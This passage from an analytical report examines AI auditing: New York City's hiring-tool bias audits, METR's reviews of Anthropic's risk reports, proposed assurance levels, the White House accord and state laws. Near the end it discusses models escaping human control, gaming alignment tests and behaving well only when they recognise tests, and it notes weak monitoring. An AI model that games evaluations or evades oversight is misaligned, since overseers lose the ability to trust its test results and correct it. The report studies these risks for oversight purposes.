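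Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, although the company sells these audits and benefits if they do. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

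### Criteria, discretion or enforcement

Employers' discretion is probably the main reason so few audits exist. Nearly all the employers that replied to Consumer Reports thought the law did not apply to them, and under such a narrow definition many were probably right. An inspector who saw the staffing company's weights of 40% each would have no violation to report. Groves and colleagues found that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions while the city was writing the rules, and civil society groups had warned that employers would use the "substantially assist" test to exempt themselves.

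Even the published audits reveal little because of the criteria they follow. If every employer in New York had followed the rules, job seekers would still have seen ratios based on median scores, pooled data and incomplete demographic records. No tool would have failed, because the city set no pass mark. New York's formula is much more precise than the forensic standard that Jin and colleagues studied, but that precision doesn't help much because the city leaves open which data goes into the formula.

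Weak enforcement made both problems worse. The Comptroller's 17 potential problems came from companies that had published something, so a careful reader could have found them without new powers. Better enforcement would have corrected these and might have exposed some employers that wrongly claimed an exemption. It would have been less likely to produce thousands of audits, because the department would first have had to learn how each employer weighed its tool's output. The available studies can't separate the three causes precisely because nobody knows how many employers use a covered tool.

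Adding only a pass mark, the most obvious improvement, could reduce the number of audits, because an employer with a ratio of 0.73 would have even more reason to adjust its weights and declare itself exempt. The city would do better to widen the definition first, for example to any tool whose score a recruiter sees before deciding. It could then require vendors to hand over data and employers to file every audit in a public register, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

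The AI Act avoids some of New York's mistakes. Its main duties fall on the provider, which usually has the documents and test results, and it treats a hiring tool that profiles applicants as high-risk no matter how much weight an employer gives the score. But the provider of a tool that doesn't profile people can conclude that it performs only a narrow procedural task and so isn't high-risk, and most other providers will assess their own compliance. National authorities will therefore need the staff and expertise to check these claims without waiting for complaints, because rejected applicants in the EU will find it as hard as those in New York to know whether they have grounds to complain.

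## Outside audits of the leading AI developers

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but nobody has settled what those auditors will check. New York City, by contrast, published a formula for its bias audits before it began enforcing them. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, still mostly follow criteria they wrote themselves.

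### Safety frameworks and risk reports

Most frontier developers have a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The developer names dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and lists the safeguards it will add when a model reaches it. The developer also runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is internal risk management, much like the credit-scoring company's rule of treating every risk that scores 10 or more.

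The developer can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updates its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about a risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a fair aim in risk management, since managers should revise a threshold once they learn it is wrong. But a threshold is of little use to an auditor if the client may change it before the audit conclusion is due.

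A risk report presents the results of this process, using arguments instead of a risk register's scores. The 186-page August report covers misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic supports its case on misalignment with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Because Claude is Anthropic's own AI, the review would score at most 1 out of 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for how far an auditor's AI differs from the client's.

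Outsiders still learn far more from a published risk report than from an unpublished risk register. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a serious lapse in its filters against biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapse, but the public learned of it months after it ended. An outside auditor who sampled traffic from each platform could probably have found it in the summer of 2025.

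### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic concluded in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In February it had called the risk very low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its review of the August claim on 20 October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". They did not run new tests on the models or inspect the records behind the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes to the review in response to Anthropic's feedback, but did not change the review's conclusions.

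Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

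The verdict may not hold for later models, because it rests on the reviewed models not being capable enough to do much damage. The misalignment section mainly covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had already published a system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.1.

METR had also examined that newer model, but only preliminarily and for a different risk, the automation of AI research. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

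### Whether the review was an audit

METR's October review meets only part of the definition of an independent audit.

| Element | METR's October review |
|---|---|
| Outside party | A separate organisation, but Anthropic could veto publication |
| Stated criteria | A claim that risk is "low", with no agreed threshold |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal report, without separate testing |
| Conclusion | A best guess, with reasons and reservations |

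The largest gap is the missing criterion. If one reviewer estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, both could call it "low", and a supervisor could not identify an error in either review. An accountant following ISAE 3000 would probably have turned the work down as an assurance engagement, because the criteria were unsuitable and the evidence was insufficient.

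The review is better described as an expert second opinion on a company's risk assessment. Readers may still have learned more from it than from a pass, because the reviewers explained why they agreed and said how little confidence they had in Anthropic's methods.

An earlier METR review came closer to an audit on one point. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one in a survey of staff about their use of the models. This counts as an audit finding because anyone with the survey data could confirm it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the original report alone, but it agreed because other evidence, including its own evaluations, showed that the model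 was incapable of such work in key domains.

METR's access has varied between reviews. For its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR (2026) received non-public text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and written answers to its questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a separate pilot, run from mid-February to mid-March, that assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

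### Employee-like access and redactions

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it was widening METR's access by giving a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should have expertise in frontier models and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

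According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

A second METR project, published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and it shows how much redactions can matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the project for eleven weeks, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The work took roughly 1,100 hours. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied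 free use of its models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

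That table is a safeguard because it shows readers where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgement about what the gaps contain. Readers of a financial audit are in a similar position, since they never see the auditor's working papers. But accountants work to detailed standards, and a supervisor can inspect their papers afterwards, whereas nobody has the power to inspect METR's.

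The same access led METR to a more specific disagreement with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Like an auditor, METR was comparing the models with a threshold that Anthropic had set in advance. But "plausible" is weaker than a finding of nonconformity, and Anthropic was free to disagree.

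In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal independence requirements for accountants performing audits.

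The staffing and social ties would be easier to fix than METR's lack of authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR would have to leave if Anthropic withdrew its invitation. METR could then embarrass Anthropic by publishing the reason. That threat may be enough while the company wants to look trustworthy, but it would matter less in a dispute over whether to delay a valuable model.

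### Frontier AI auditing and its four assurance levels

In January 2026, before any of these reviews, Brundage and colleagues described what a full audit of a frontier developer might involve. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, an outside party gets extensive but secure access to a developer's non-public information. It uses this to check rigorously whether what the developer says about safety and security is true, and whether the developer's systems and working methods meet the standards that apply to them. They use "frontier" to mean general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available.

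They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

- people deliberately misusing a system, for example for cyberattacks
- a system behaving in ways nobody intended
- theft of a model or of users' data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI

The audit would cover the whole company. A model that passes every test can still cause harm if thieves copy it, if staff use a more dangerous version internally, or if managers ignore a warning. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge an organisation by examining one component. For example, Anthropic's filters could have performed perfectly in a test on the public version of Claude while 133 million exchanges bypassed them on another platform.

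The proposal also includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much to trust an audit's conclusion. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a particular system at AAL-1 to continuous verification at AAL-4.

| Level | Access and scope | What readers must take on trust | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with heavy use of information from the company | Much of what the company tells the auditor | Matches the best current practice |
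| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a broader view of company-level risks | Less of what the company states | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few of the company's assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Very little | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that it never trained a model on the questions used to test its safety. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the developer's description of its training data and test the model on some new questions. At AAL-2, the auditor might also search internal training records and interview the engineers. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that the records are complete and that no unrecorded training took place on any of the company's computers. That could mean accounting for the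 use of many thousands of chips without learning the company's trade secrets.

Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest levels not yet achievable, for both technical and organisational reasons, and call for research and pilot projects to make them so. They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general. METR's October review probably doesn't meet even AAL-1, because the reviewers tested nothing themselves. The embedded team's work looks closer to AAL-2, at least for the questions it studies.

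Because results go out of date quickly, the proposal would also have each audit conclusion come with the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one of them stopped holding. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily. Under this rule, METR's October verdict would have lapsed as soon as a more capable model came into use.

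To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would have final approval of its standards. They argue that this would combine public legitimacy with the private sector's speed. Their case is stronger for AI than for most fields because very few outsiders could tell a good frontier audit from a bad one.

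Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments or would gain from demand for them, including METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and UL Solutions. Contributors don't necessarily agree with every claim, and only Brundage, the corresponding author, endorses the whole paper.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, gives much less detail. The six companies that signed it committed to technical safety controls, an internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Semafor described the accord as "nonbinding", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that breaks it therefore faces bad publicity and perhaps the administration's displeasure, but no penalty under the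 accord itself.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but Stan reports that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The table lists each one with its nearest equivalent in risk management or auditing.

| Layer | Deadline | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Risk treatment, to criteria the company sets |
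| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Risk monitoring, or internal audit if the team is separate from the developers and checks against stated criteria |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Independent audit, if there are suitable criteria and no conflict of interest |
| Independent board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Board oversight of both |

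Three of the four layers therefore belong to the company's own governance. A company also has to hire its auditor by the end of December, a month before the minimum internal standards that serve as the audit criteria have to be in place. ISO/IEC 17000 calls for the criteria to come first.

A company could use the gap to ask the new auditor whether its draft standards are precise enough to check. If the auditor helped write them, it would later be auditing its own work. The board committees may also have little to review in January, because the auditors have no deadline.

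### Who counts as an external auditor

Desai calls the accord's failure to define an auditor a loophole. To meet the December deadline, one company might hire an accounting firm to confirm that its internal team exists and keeps records. Another might ask a certification body to assess its management system against ISO/IEC 42001, and a third might hire specialists to test whether its latest model can hack into a bank. All three could announce that they had hired an external auditor, but only the third would learn much about what its model can do.

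Anthropic describes the accord even more broadly, as a pledge by companies to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators", and mentions its arrangement with METR in the same announcement. An evaluator that measures a model's abilities doesn't have to judge whether any criteria have been met, though its work may be what the public needs.

The critics have a commercial interest in a strict definition based on accreditation, which would favour their firms over a research organisation such as METR. Desai runs Schellman, which provides the accredited services she recommends, and another critic works for A-LIGN, which also sells audits and certificates. The critics' point is still correct, because the accord gives readers no way to tell a demanding auditor from an undemanding one. Instead of accreditation, a definition could require auditors to show that they can do the particular work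 and to disclose their fees and other ties to the company.

### State laws and federal proposals

Voluntary promises would matter less if the law required audits, but so far little of it does.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
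| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None required |
| Illinois's AI safety law | Enacted | Audit required |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Proposed | Federal evaluations, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (US Senate) | Proposed | Federal approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (US Congress) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
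| Draft on independent verification organisations (US Congress) | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Private bodies with a federal licence |

California's law applies in full to developers of very large models with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes the extent of any third-party evaluation, though they may report that there was none. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a breach of the developer's own framework. The law therefore makes an internal risk management document partly enforceable without requiring an independent check that the company follows it.

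SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits, and an early version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030. Amodei wrote in the reply to Calvin that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. New York's law largely follows California's, requiring developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents.

Illinois has gone further by requiring audits of AI developers, and Bramwell asked in a column who would carry them out. The requirement may attract new auditors, as the Digital Services Act did for platform audits, but the first developers audited will have to choose from a small and untested group.

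None of the three major proposals in Congress (FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI) had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. All three rely mainly on government examiners, who don't depend on developers as clients but need the expertise to challenge them. The June draft would rely on licensed private bodies instead.

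The companies have also tried to influence federal legislation. Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that resembled the FRONTIER Act but was tougher in some provisions and softer in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he doubted it was better than passing no bill.

### The case against early mandates

The most familiar objection to compulsory audits is their cost. If a frontier audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.4% of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million a year, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million. A revenue threshold like California's solves most of this problem, but it would exempt small companies with very capable models, which could be just as dangerous to users.

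Bad audits could also create false confidence. If companies announce that they have auditors, customers and legislators may assume that someone has confirmed the models are safe. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a right to outside scrutiny can also go unused. Anthropic's trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not. Supporters of audits can answer that assurance levels would help, because readers could tell from a label such as AAL-1 that the auditor relied heavily on the company. But this works only if readers know what the label means, and few buyers of "ISO-certified" products read the scope of the certificate.

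The hardest objection to answer is that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to game them. The companies' claims are also too vague to prove or disprove cleanly. Cotra was involved in METR's investigations but wrote in a personal capacity.

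METR's November estimate supports her argument. METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If a standard required a developer to pause when progress exceeded twice the earlier rate, two competent auditors with the same data could reach opposite conclusions, and both could defend their choices.

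Cotra would rather have third parties investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, outside scientists could join the debate about standards, and readers could judge the quality of the investigation. The plan is attractive, but the November redactions show its limits. The developer decides what to remove, and evidence that would help a rival copy a safety method may also help it build a stronger model.

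Her argument applies most strongly to broad claims such as "the risk is low", and much less to factual questions about what a company did. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of misalignment to check whether filters ran on every platform, whether a survey counted its missing answers correctly, or whether a developer completed the tests its own framework requires before a release. Legislators could require audits of such facts now and leave overall risk to open investigation until measurements improve. Companies might then put their effort into what auditors can check. A developer could have perfect records of every required test and still have a model that behaves well only because it recognises the tests.
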